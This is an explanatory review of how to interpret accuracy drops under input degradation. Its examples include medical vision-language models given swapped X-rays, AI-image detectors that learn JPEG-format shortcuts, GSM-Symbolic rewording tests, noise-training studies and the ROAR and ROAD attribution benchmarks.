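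If accuracy stays high without the input, the next step is to swap in an input that has a different correct answer. Lotfinia and colleagues asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular condition. They then replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. For each model, the table covers only the questions it originally answered correctly.

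| Model | Correct answers kept with no X-ray | Answers changed by an X-ray with the same label | Answers changed by an X-ray with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | None, because it declined to answer | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer about twice as often when its X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label as when it was swapped for one with the same label. It was therefore responding to medically relevant content, even though it kept almost two-thirds of its correct answers without an X-ray. Gemma-4-26B responded to the swaps in a similar way but kept no correct answers without an X-ray. The difference in the second column mainly reflects what the two models do when the image is missing.

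Mistral-Small-4-119B also changed its answers when the images were swapped, but about equally often whether or not the label changed, so there is little sign that it used the images to identify the condition in question. This comparison is important because any change of image might alter an unstable model's answers. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. None of the models did very well, since an ideal model would have changed every correct answer when the label reversed.

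A model can keep some of its correct answers after degradation just because it favors one answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same image of random noise, the three models that used the X-rays answered "no" whenever they answered at all. They kept 25 to 41% of their correct answers, but only because the correct answer to those questions was "no". Balanced accuracy, which weights "yes" and "no" cases equally, avoids this problem.

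Testing parts of the input separately can reveal redundancy. Gichoya and colleagues found that one ninth of an X-ray was often enough for accurate prediction, and Sun and colleagues found that words, formatting and translated content were each enough for high accuracy on their own.

Judging robustness requires comparing models. If two models do equally well on clean inputs but one does better on the same degraded inputs, those inputs still contained useful information and the better model was using more of it. Carter and colleagues trained some networks on images with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out, and blanked out the same proportion in the test images. This lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on otherwise clean images but raised it by 5 to 6 points on images with noise, blur or other corruption. These networks also needed more pixels to reach a confident answer, which suggests that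 they depended less on tiny patterns.

A robust model should also recognise when there is too little evidence left to answer. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave the medical model MedGemma images that it had classified correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in stages until the images were completely black. The model could decline to answer at any stage. When its share of confident, correct answers had fallen to what it could have scored by always giving the same answer, it still gave a medical answer in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

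Some of those answers were correct, and Hao and Floresca note that a model that keeps answering hasn't necessarily stopped using the image. They also measured how strongly the text of each question pointed to the correct answer. This measure predicted whether MedGemma would keep answering, but the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.67, so clues in the wording seem to explain only part of why it did.

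## Can a model that relies on a shortcut also show a sharp drop?

The photographer's watermark that vanishes under a little blur was a hypothetical example, but real classifiers also rely on cues that are easily destroyed. Some people therefore take a sharp drop as a sign that the model was using a fragile artefact. They are sometimes right, but a fragile cue is not always an artefact.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

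Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the labels of new images. Tiny changes to the pixels can make these patterns point to a different label. Training a network for accuracy alone does not favor patterns that people can see, so the network learns both kinds.

They supported the argument with a relabelling experiment. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated it on five collections of small medical images:

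1. Train a network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a label at random and alter the image until the network gives that label. No pixel may change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels.
3. Store the altered image under the randomly chosen label.
4. Train a second network on the altered images alone, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

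To a radiologist, the new training set looks like ordinary images with random labels. A healthy chest X-ray might be labeled "pneumonia". Visible anatomy no longer predicts the label, so a network that could use only anatomy would learn nothing. But the second network learned enough from the invisible patterns to classify new images fairly well. It got 59.2% right on slides of nine kinds of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% right on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

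Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to give stable answers under slight changes to the image, which discourages them from using fragile patterns. They then tested ordinary and stable networks on images with noise, blur, compression and other damage. The table shows each network's balanced accuracy and the share of above-chance accuracy it kept, for two of the five collections.

| Images and training | Clean images | Damaged images | Chance-corrected retention |
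|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 18% |
| Tissue slides, stable training | 76.1% | 45.8% | 53% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% | 5% |
| Retinal scans, stable training | 72.6% | 60.9% | 75% |

The ordinary networks were more accurate on clean images and lost far more accuracy on damaged ones, so the fragile patterns seem to account for both their higher accuracy and their sharper drop. Part of the difference may come from the stable networks' training, which included slightly altered images. On the pneumonia X-rays, however, the stable network did not do best on damaged images, and the network trained only on invisible patterns still did well, so a pattern that breaks under a carefully chosen change can survive ordinary damage.

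Nobody has established whether these patterns are task-relevant. They might be real tissue texture too fine for people to notice, which would predict the label at any hospital, or they might come from one laboratory's staining or scanning equipment and fail to predict it elsewhere. The accuracy drop would look the same in either case. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial damage, and they suggest testing images from independent sources next.

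Some of the disagreement about such patterns is about what "shortcut" means. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three meanings in the literature: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that breaks under tiny adversarial changes. In the third sense, a fragile feature is a shortcut by definition, but it won't necessarily fail where people use the model.

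### Detectors of AI-generated images

Software that distinguishes AI-generated images from photographs offers a practical test, because its accuracy often falls on compressed or resized images. Generated images can look exactly like photographs, so Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) point out in *BIAS-ID* that a detector should use the faint traces that a camera or an image generator leaves in the pixels. JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, can destroy these task-relevant features. *DailyBench* (2026) interprets large drops under compression as a sign that a detector depends on such traces.

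File format is another possible cause. Many training sets store photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files, which discard no image data. A detector trained on them can learn to recognize JPEG compression rather than signs that an image was generated.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tried to find out which of the two had happened. They trained networks on GenImage, a large collection with this difference in format, then compressed the test images. Accuracy fell sharply even at a quality setting of 95 out of 100 because the networks mistook compressed generated images for photographs, as either explanation would predict.

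Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed real photographs and compressed them. One network classified 80.5% of them as real before compression, 94.8% at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs contain no generator traces to destroy, so the researchers concluded that compression itself made the network more likely to answer "real".

This argument has a gap. A detector that answers "real" unless it finds something resembling a generator trace might mistake fine detail in some photographs for a trace. Compression would then raise its accuracy by removing that detail. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Grommelt and colleagues trained new networks on photographs and generated images that all had the same compression quality, 96. The table gives accuracy averaged over every pairing of training generator and test generator, where guessing gives 50%.

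| Quality of the compressed test images | Trained on the original files | Trained on files of equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

The clearest case was BigGAN, an older image generator. The network trained on the original files classified every BigGAN image as a photograph when the images were compressed to quality 95. The network trained on equal files did almost as well as before down to quality 60. The BigGAN images must therefore still have contained usable traces at quality 95, so the first network's failure can't be explained by compression destroying all of those traces.

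But accuracy in the right-hand column also falls. These networks could not have learned to rely on a difference in format, yet their accuracy above chance at quality 60 was less than a third of what it was at quality 95. The original networks had probably learned to use both file format and generator traces, and compression made it harder to use either.

The networks had also learned to use image size, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while photographs vary. When Grommelt and colleagues equalised both size and compression, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even with less than a quarter of the training images. This gain is good evidence that size and compression had been shortcuts, since removing them helped the networks recognise images from generators they had not been trained on.

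### Which way do the scores move?

Ricker and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two causes without retraining. A detector gives each image a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated), and they measure

score shift = score after compression − score before compression

If compression destroys the traces, scores for photographs rise towards the middle and scores for generated images fall towards it, so the two shifts roughly cancel. If the detector relies on file format instead, compression shifts both sets of scores in the same direction.

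They demonstrated this by training three detectors on the same pictures with different compression. These are the average shifts over a range of JPEG qualities:

| Training images | Shift for photographs | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds compressed at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

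The last two detectors had learned opposite rules, but a standard robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and measures accuracy, gave very similar results for both. Such a test would show that something was wrong but wouldn't identify the problem.

A format shortcut can even make accuracy rise when images are compressed. Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors, including AIDE. Compression lowered AIDE's scores by an average of 0.55 for photographs and 0.53 for generated images. Scores cannot go below 0, so the uncompressed photographs must have averaged at least 0.55, which is on the "generated" side of the scale. Compression corrected many of those mistakes and improved AIDE's accuracy on this collection, so someone looking only for a drop would have judged it robust.

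The direction of the shift is still not conclusive. If a detector outputs "real" by default, destroying the traces lowers its scores for generated images, while its scores for photographs stay near 0. The shifts then don't cancel, even though the detector has learned nothing about format. It is stronger evidence of learning about format if the scores for photographs also fall a long way, as AIDE's did.

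In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave photographs and generated images different formats, then swapped the formats. For example, they compared compressed photographs with untouched generated images, and then the reverse. The swap changed the AUC of eight of the ten trained detectors by an average of 5.7 to 35.7 points, and that of the other two by 3.0 and 0.6 points.

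Damage to the traces could explain some of this, because compressing only the generated images makes them harder to detect. But it can't explain why the AUC of a detector called NPR fell to 13% with the least favourable pair of formats, since a detector that had lost all its information would score 50%. NPR usually rated photographs as more likely to be generated than the generated images, so some cue must have misled it.

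File format can distort a degradation curve even when a detector had no training in which to learn it. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested scores computed with existing networks not trained for this task. The AUC of one score, which compares an image with its reconstruction, rose from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy compression. When they saved all the images in the same format before testing, half of the rise disappeared, and images from BigGAN accounted for nearly all of the rest. On the same-format files, a version of the score that used a different network fell from 0.835 to 0.775.

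Sometimes the cause of a sharp drop remains unknown. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined three detectors into a system that was 94.7% accurate on 2,000 pictures of faces, but its accuracy on 80 screenshots was indistinguishable from guessing. They later found that the compression settings recorded in the face files were enough to separate the real faces from the generated ones. The system may have failed on screenshots because this cue was missing, or because what it had learned about generated faces did not apply to screenshots.

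### Maths questions with new names and numbers

Recognising a memorised test question is also a shortcut, because it gives the answer only on that test. A small change to the question can be enough to make this shortcut fail, as Bordt and colleagues found with well-known tabular datasets.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for this in GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths questions. They turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps to the answer. Of the 25 language models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers affected accuracy more than changing the names. The drop was noticeable for Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5, but negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

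Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions were in the models' training data. They also hypothesized, more broadly, that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solutions they have seen.

Unlike a drop under blur or noise, a drop in this kind of test is evidence against the model relying on relevant features. A blurred photograph has lost some of the evidence for its label, so even an ideal classifier may fail. A maths question with new names still contains everything needed to solve it, so an ideal solver would do just as well. If a drop after rewording has a probability of 0.1 for a model that works out the answer and 0.6 for one that has memorised it, observing the drop lowers the probability that the model works out the answer from 50% to 14%. In the earlier example, a drop under degradation raised the probability that the model relies on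 relevant features from 50% to 57%.

The argument holds only if the new versions are no harder than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K for this reason. But Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the new versions tended to be larger. They repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a statistical test that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change between the original and new versions. For four of those, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

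The other 12 models showed no significant change, but they may still have been affected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably. The 21 models that did better on the originals are not independent pieces of evidence, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would have done better on them.

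*Towards more rigorous evaluations* also uses the study as an example of gaps in statistical analysis. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the new questions as 50 sets of 100, and were struck that Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart by chance alone. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much harder than others, but a 12-point gap is not in itself a sign of fragile reasoning.

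In the study's most striking result, adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and reduced GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.0%. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original sentences were not public, so the new test used 945 written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the new sentences as truly irrelevant, and accuracy on the questions with those sentences fell by 0 to 2 points.

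One of the rejected sentences stated that a referee's review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, and a careful reader might well adjust the total. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from models using information that reasonably seemed relevant. However, 117 questions could be too few to detect a real drop of a few points, and the filter may have kept the sentences that were easiest to ignore. A second language model, used as a check, would have kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, but the drops were not statistically significant with its selection either.

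### Shortcuts that survive

Degrading an image reveals that a model relies on a shortcut only if it damages the shortcut. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* describes an experiment in which a shortcut survived severe damage to the rest of the image. The experimenters laid a texture over small photographs from ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs, and controlled how often the texture matched the category. They then trained simple classifiers on the outputs of several fixed image encoders. In one condition, the texture always matched the category, but the training photographs were degraded.

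They tested each classifier on images with the texture removed and the object still visible, and on images with the object degraded until almost only the texture remained.

| Training | Accuracy with the texture removed | Answers that followed the texture with the object nearly gone |
|---|---|---|
| Texture matched no more often than chance | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| Texture always matched | 35.6% | 83.7% |
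| Texture always matched, photographs degraded | 12.9% | 98.1% |

The classifiers in the bottom row can produce either kind of curve while relying on the same texture shortcut. They were 83.6% accurate on test images with matching textures and visible objects. If an experimenter destroys the objects almost completely but leaves the matching textures, accuracy should not fall, because about 98% of the answers then follow the texture. If the experimenter removes the textures instead, accuracy falls to 12.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

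The texture accounts for only part of the difference between 65.9% and 12.9%, because the classifiers in the bottom row had also never trained on clear photographs. Those in the middle row trained on clear photographs with equally reliable textures and got 35.6%. It is therefore fairer to compare 65.9% with 35.6%, which is still a large loss.

Degrading the training images made the objects harder to use but left the texture as predictive as before, so it did not push the classifiers towards the objects. Li and colleagues saw something similar with handwritten digits in two colours. Their networks had to tell low digits from high ones, and colour was a shortcut. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour. A likely reason is that a digit's colour is the same across many pixels, so the noise averages out, while its shape depends on where particular strokes are.

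The probability that a model relying on a shortcut shows a sharp drop therefore varies with the shortcut and the degradation. The illustrative value of 0.6 used earlier would be far too high for these textures if an experimenter blurred only the objects, and too low if the experimenter removed the textures. To estimate the probability for a real model, we need to know which shortcuts the training data offered and how the chosen degradation affects each one.

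## Is the drop due to lost information or to unfamiliar inputs?

Adding noise to a photograph removes some information about what it shows. It also makes the picture unlike anything in a training set of clear photographs. Either change can lower accuracy, and the degradation curve may look the same in both cases.

A 2017 experiment suggests how much unfamiliarity can matter. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues compared five people with three networks that were well known at the time. Both the people and the networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, bottle and car, and the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The researchers then added a little random noise to every pixel.

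| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with slight noise | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 37% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 20% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the clean pictures, but its accuracy fell 46 points under noise that lowered people's by only 5. People could still name three-quarters of the objects, so the noisy pictures must have contained enough information to do so. At least 31 of VGG-16's 46 points (75.1 − 44.0) were therefore not due to lost information. The true number may be higher, because people might have done better with a longer look.

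Under heavier noise, the networks gave almost every picture one of a few labels. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People kept using all the categories. The networks' most frequent answers changed with the kind of degradation and did not match the most common categories in their training data, which would have been sensible guesses. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks may have treated the noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. If so, we can learn little from these errors about how the networks recognise a dog in a clear photograph.

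### Splitting the drop in two

In *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016) asked whether noise makes categories harder to separate or whether models trained on clean images are just unprepared for it. They pointed out that testing only models trained on clean images cannot answer this, so they trained a separate classifier on each kind and level of noise and tested every classifier on every version of the images.

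For each kind of noise, the classifier trained on it generally did best, so part of the accuracy drop came from unfamiliar inputs. But no classifier did as well on noisy images as the clean-trained classifier did on clean ones, which suggests that the noise had also removed useful information.

This method is a retraining control: training a fresh model on degraded inputs to see how much label information they still hold. It splits the drop as follows:

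total drop = (clean accuracy − retrained accuracy) + (retrained accuracy − original model's degraded accuracy)

"Retrained accuracy" is the new model's accuracy on degraded inputs. The difference between clean and retrained accuracy estimates the effect of lost information, and the rest of the drop estimates the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of clean photographs right and 55% of blurred ones. A new model trained on blurred photographs gets 85% of blurred ones right. Of the 40-point drop, 10 points come from lost information (95 − 85) and 30 from unfamiliar inputs (85 − 55).

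In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur in photographs on the web. They tested a large network trained on web images, then trained it further on pictures with these distortions. Before this further training, the network scored 99.8% on clean pictures. The last two columns below apply the formula to their results.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lost information | Unfamiliarity |
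|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture redrawn as bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 6.2 points | 42.4 points |
| Shifted strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 points | 27.0 points |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | 2.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Geometric shapes on top | 64.4% | 89.8% | 10.0 points | 25.4 points |
| Mosaic of other small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% | 19.2 points | 35.4 points |
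| Patches of other pictures on top | 24.6% | 67.4% | 32.4 points | 42.8 points |

By this estimate, unfamiliarity accounts for more than half of the drop under every distortion. The estimated loss of information is largest for the pasted patches, as expected, since they hide parts of the object. The vertical lines lowered the original accuracy by almost half, but they seem to have removed very little information that the network still needs after learning to handle them.

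### What the split can get wrong

Imperfect training makes the loss of information look larger than it is. If better training could have raised the new model's accuracy from 85% to 90% in the example above, only 5 points of the drop would come from lost information and 35 from unfamiliarity. Paranhos da Costa and colleagues used simple linear classifiers that received only summaries of each image's textures or edges, so their noisy images may have contained plenty of information that the classifiers could not use.

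A more serious problem is that the new model may use different features. Suppose the original classifier identifies a sparrow by the stripe above its eye, and blur removes the stripe but leaves the colour of its breast. A new model trained on blurred photographs could learn to use the breast colour and reach 85%. The formula would attribute 30 points to unfamiliarity, even though the original classifier would have failed because blur removed the stripe it depended on.

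The "unfamiliarity" part of the formula therefore measures how much accuracy retraining can recover, whatever the reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiment. They think their network probably did so well after the extra training because it used features that people do not, and they offer the result only as a measure of how much learnable signal remains. For the same reason, the X-ray models that Gichoya and colleagues trained on filtered images are limited as evidence about an original model.

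Retraining a model on degraded inputs can show that the accuracy drop was avoidable, but that result alone doesn't establish that the original model relied on task-relevant features and failed only because the noise was unfamiliar.

### Training networks on noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks from scratch on degraded pictures in a larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Each network consistently beat people on the kind of degradation it had trained on, so the networks' earlier failures were not due to a basic inability to recognise objects in noise.

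But the improvement was very narrow. One kind of noise shifted the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. Another, called salt-and-pepper noise, turned random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either had close to chance accuracy on the other.

Training on a wider range of degradations did not solve this. The researchers trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Accuracy on the missing kind was only 11 to 14%, where chance is about 6%, while a network trained on that exact noise scored above 70%. So for networks of the same design, accuracy under the same noise could fall steeply or much more gradually, depending on whether they had trained on that noise or only on a similar-looking one.

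A retraining control must therefore use the same degradation as the test. An existing model described by its developers as "robust to noise" is a poor substitute, because it may have trained on a different kind of noise. The length of training matters too. One network trained for twice as many rounds, on images of which half were clean or degraded in another way, and did better than a network trained on the noise alone. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the longer training was largely responsible. If so, judging by the network with shorter training would overstate how much information the noise had removed.

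Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, later found more transfer between kinds of noise. Networks trained on one kind of random pixel noise also handled salt-and-pepper noise well, and a network trained on artificial noise was better than a standard one at recognising vehicles in real photographs of rain, snow and fog. The two studies differ in several ways, and it is not clear which difference matters most. For example, Jang and colleagues started with networks that had already learned from clear photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

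### Did noise training change the features?

Jang and colleagues also looked for evidence of what their networks were using. They mixed each photograph with noise:

mixed picture = *w* × photograph + (1 − *w*) × noise

Here *w* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clear photograph. An observer's threshold is the value of *w* at which it got half of the pictures right, so a lower threshold means greater tolerance of noise. With independent noise on each pixel, the average threshold was 0.26 for 20 people and 0.54 for eight standard networks. With patchy noise, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, it was 0.32 for people and 0.45 for the networks.

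People did worse with patchy noise than with independent noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. This surprised the researchers, because averaging neighbouring pixels can remove much of the independent noise. After they trained the network VGG-19 on both kinds of noise, it beat all 20 people and, like them, did better with independent noise. The standard networks' extra difficulty with independent noise therefore seems to have come from their training rather than from a lack of information in the pictures.

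In another experiment, people watched 800 photographs slowly emerge from noise, stopped each one when they recognised the object, and marked the parts of the picture they had relied on. The researchers compared these responses with two versions of VGG-19, one trained on noisy pictures and the other given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures only.

The noise level at which people recognised each object correlated more strongly with that of the noise-trained version (0.53) than with that of the clean-trained version (0.24). Both correlations were well below the 0.94 between groups of people. In brain scans of eight people, the noise-trained version's internal responses also matched activity in the visual parts of the brain more closely than the clean-trained version's did.

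When the pictures were almost clear, the regions that seemed important to each version of VGG-19 were a fairly good match for the regions people marked. In heavy noise, only the noise-trained version's regions still matched. The version whose accuracy dropped early had therefore apparently relied on sensible regions before the noise disrupted it. But the noise-trained version, whose accuracy dropped later, had relied on similar regions, so the early drop was not a sign of better features.

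This comparison depends on estimates of which pixels matter to a network, and these estimates can be unreliable. Even if they are right, a network and a person could use different details in the same part of a picture.

### A few hundred noisy pictures

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, found that networks can quickly overcome this kind of unfamiliarity. They gave six networks trained on clear photographs extra training on just 800 noisy pictures, 50 from each of 16 categories. Afterwards the networks tolerated about as much noise as people did, even in pictures they had not seen before. With only 50 noisy pictures of teapots, a network probably learned to use much of what it already knew, rather than learning an entirely new way to recognise teapots.

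A second experiment supports this explanation. Jang and Tong trained some networks only on noisy images of animals and others only on noisy images of objects, such as teapots and jeeps. Both groups improved most on the categories they were trained on, but also improved on the others. A network that gets better at recognising noisy jeeps after training only on noisy animals must have learned something general about noise.

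The researchers then repeated the training with VGG-19 but allowed only the first four of its 19 layers to change. The early layers respond to simple visual patterns, and the later ones hold more information about particular objects. Recognition of both animals and objects still improved strongly.

This is better evidence of unfamiliarity than an ordinary retraining control, because most of the network could not learn new features. The early layers might still have changed which details they passed on. But if the later layers could recognise objects in noisy images without being changed, much of the original drop must have come from how the early layers processed the noise. That part of the drop did not depend on whether the network recognised a jeep by its wheels or by the road beneath it.

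People also improved with practice, but only on the category they had trained on, whether animals or objects. Networks that had first trained on moderately noisy pictures showed the same pattern. Jang and Tong infer that people had already acquired a general tolerance of noise from everyday experience, such as looking through rain and snow. The 2017 comparison was therefore partly between observers with different amounts of practice.

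Practice with the exact distortion cannot be the whole explanation, though. The 2017 study also used an artificial distortion that people are very unlikely to have seen before. At one intermediate strength, people still got 75% right, while the networks averaged 38%.

Jang and Tong's networks also did better on several related kinds of degradation, including other random noise and compression. They improved little or not at all on most of the others in the standard benchmark, so a model's familiarity with noise doesn't necessarily extend to blur.

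### Deleting the pixels that seem important

The same confound affects a common way of testing explanations of a network's decisions. Many explanation methods rank an image's pixels by how much they contributed to the network's answer. To test a ranking, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how quickly accuracy falls. A sharp drop is supposed to show that the ranking found the pixels the network relied on.

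*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. By the formula above, only about 13 of the 76 lost points came from missing information.

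They therefore proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and the test pictures, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. If accuracy still falls sharply, the deleted pixels must have contained information that the rest of the picture could not replace. Three widely used ranking methods had seemed to work without retraining, but with it they did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often worse.

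But a test that retrains the model no longer measures the original model directly. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately used a bad ranking that put the 12 uninformative inputs first, and deleted inputs in that order. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while the retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They considered this a success for ROAR because it showed that the ranking was bad.

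The original model may still have relied on the 12 uninformative inputs. According to the formula for the data, one source of noise affected all 16 inputs, so the model could have used the uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. If it did, the early drop reflected the loss of information it relied on. The retrained models could learn to cancel the noise using only the four informative inputs. Retraining therefore showed that the other 12 were replaceable, but not that the original model didn't use them.

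### The shape of the hole

Retraining can also make a degraded picture seem to hold more information than its remaining pixels do. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good ranking method will rank the object's pixels as important. After those pixels are removed, a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole.

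The pattern of deletion can add information in real pictures too. Rong and colleagues trained a network on small photographs from ten categories, but showed it only which pixels a ranking method had selected, not their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Imperfect training makes the retraining control overstate how much information the deletion removed from the picture, but here the control understates it, because the pattern of deletion adds some back.

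Random deletion does not have this problem. For other deletions, Rong and colleagues proposed filling the holes so that a network cannot easily find them. Their method, ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and then adds a little noise.

The new filling made the test more consistent. A good ranking should do well whether researchers delete the most important pixels first or the least important ones first. The correlation between how these two versions of the test ordered eight ranking methods rose from −0.01 with a constant colour in the holes to 0.61 with the new filling. The filled pictures were also more like the images the original network was trained on, so tests with and without retraining gave similar orderings. Rong and colleagues concluded that researchers could skip the retraining,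 which cut the computing time by about 99%.

Neither ROAR nor ROAD fully separates a network's reliance on certain pixels from the effect of removing them. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that ranking methods produce. Blurring cannot add information about the network, by the data processing inequality, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78.

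The likely reason is that blurring joins scattered pixels into patches, and deleting a patch does more damage than deleting scattered pixels. Song and colleagues demonstrated this difference with photographs of 200 bird species. They deleted either random scattered pixels or a single random rectangle, and trained new networks each time.

| Share of the picture deleted | Accuracy after deleting scattered pixels | Accuracy after deleting one rectangle |
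|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When scattered pixels are missing, their neighbours still show roughly what was there, but a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. The choice of pixels had nothing to do with any network's decisions, and retraining had removed most of the inputs' unfamiliarity. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply just because the deletion removed information that any classifier would need.

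### Multimodal models before and after fine-tuning

In recent models, unfamiliarity probably explains less of the drop under ordinary blur or compression than it did in 2017. Li and colleagues found many examples of noise, blur, bad weather and compression in a large collection of web images used for training. Even on their six new distortions, the best models now match or beat the best people overall, although people still do better on the most severe version of the vertical-line distortion.

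Models still do worse with degraded images on harder tasks. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 multimodal models, which take both images and text, on questions about the positions, sizes and number of objects in indoor scenes. The researchers degraded the images in nine ways, including motion blur, haze and low light, without changing the correct answers. Every model did worse on average with the degraded images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 63.1% to 56.7%, and GPT-5.4 from 50.3% to 46.2%.

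They then fine-tuned two smaller models, meaning that they gave them further training, on nearly a million questions with degraded images from other scenes.

| | Clean images | Degraded images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 42.1% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning | 73.2% | 66.1% | 7.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B before fine-tuning | 46.7% | 41.4% | 5.3 points |
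| InternVL3.5-8B after fine-tuning | 70.9% | 65.2% | 5.7 points |
| People | 80.4% | 59.5% | 20.9 points |

Qwen3-VL-8B's score on degraded images rose by 24 points and passed the human score, so the images contained more usable information than people's answers suggested. Human accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible with a degraded image.

But the formula for splitting the drop doesn't work here. It attributes −17 points to lost information (49.1 − 66.1), which would mean that degrading the images added information. This happens because fine-tuning taught the models how to answer this kind of question as well as how to cope with degraded images. The score on clean images also rose by 24 points, and the drop did not shrink at all.

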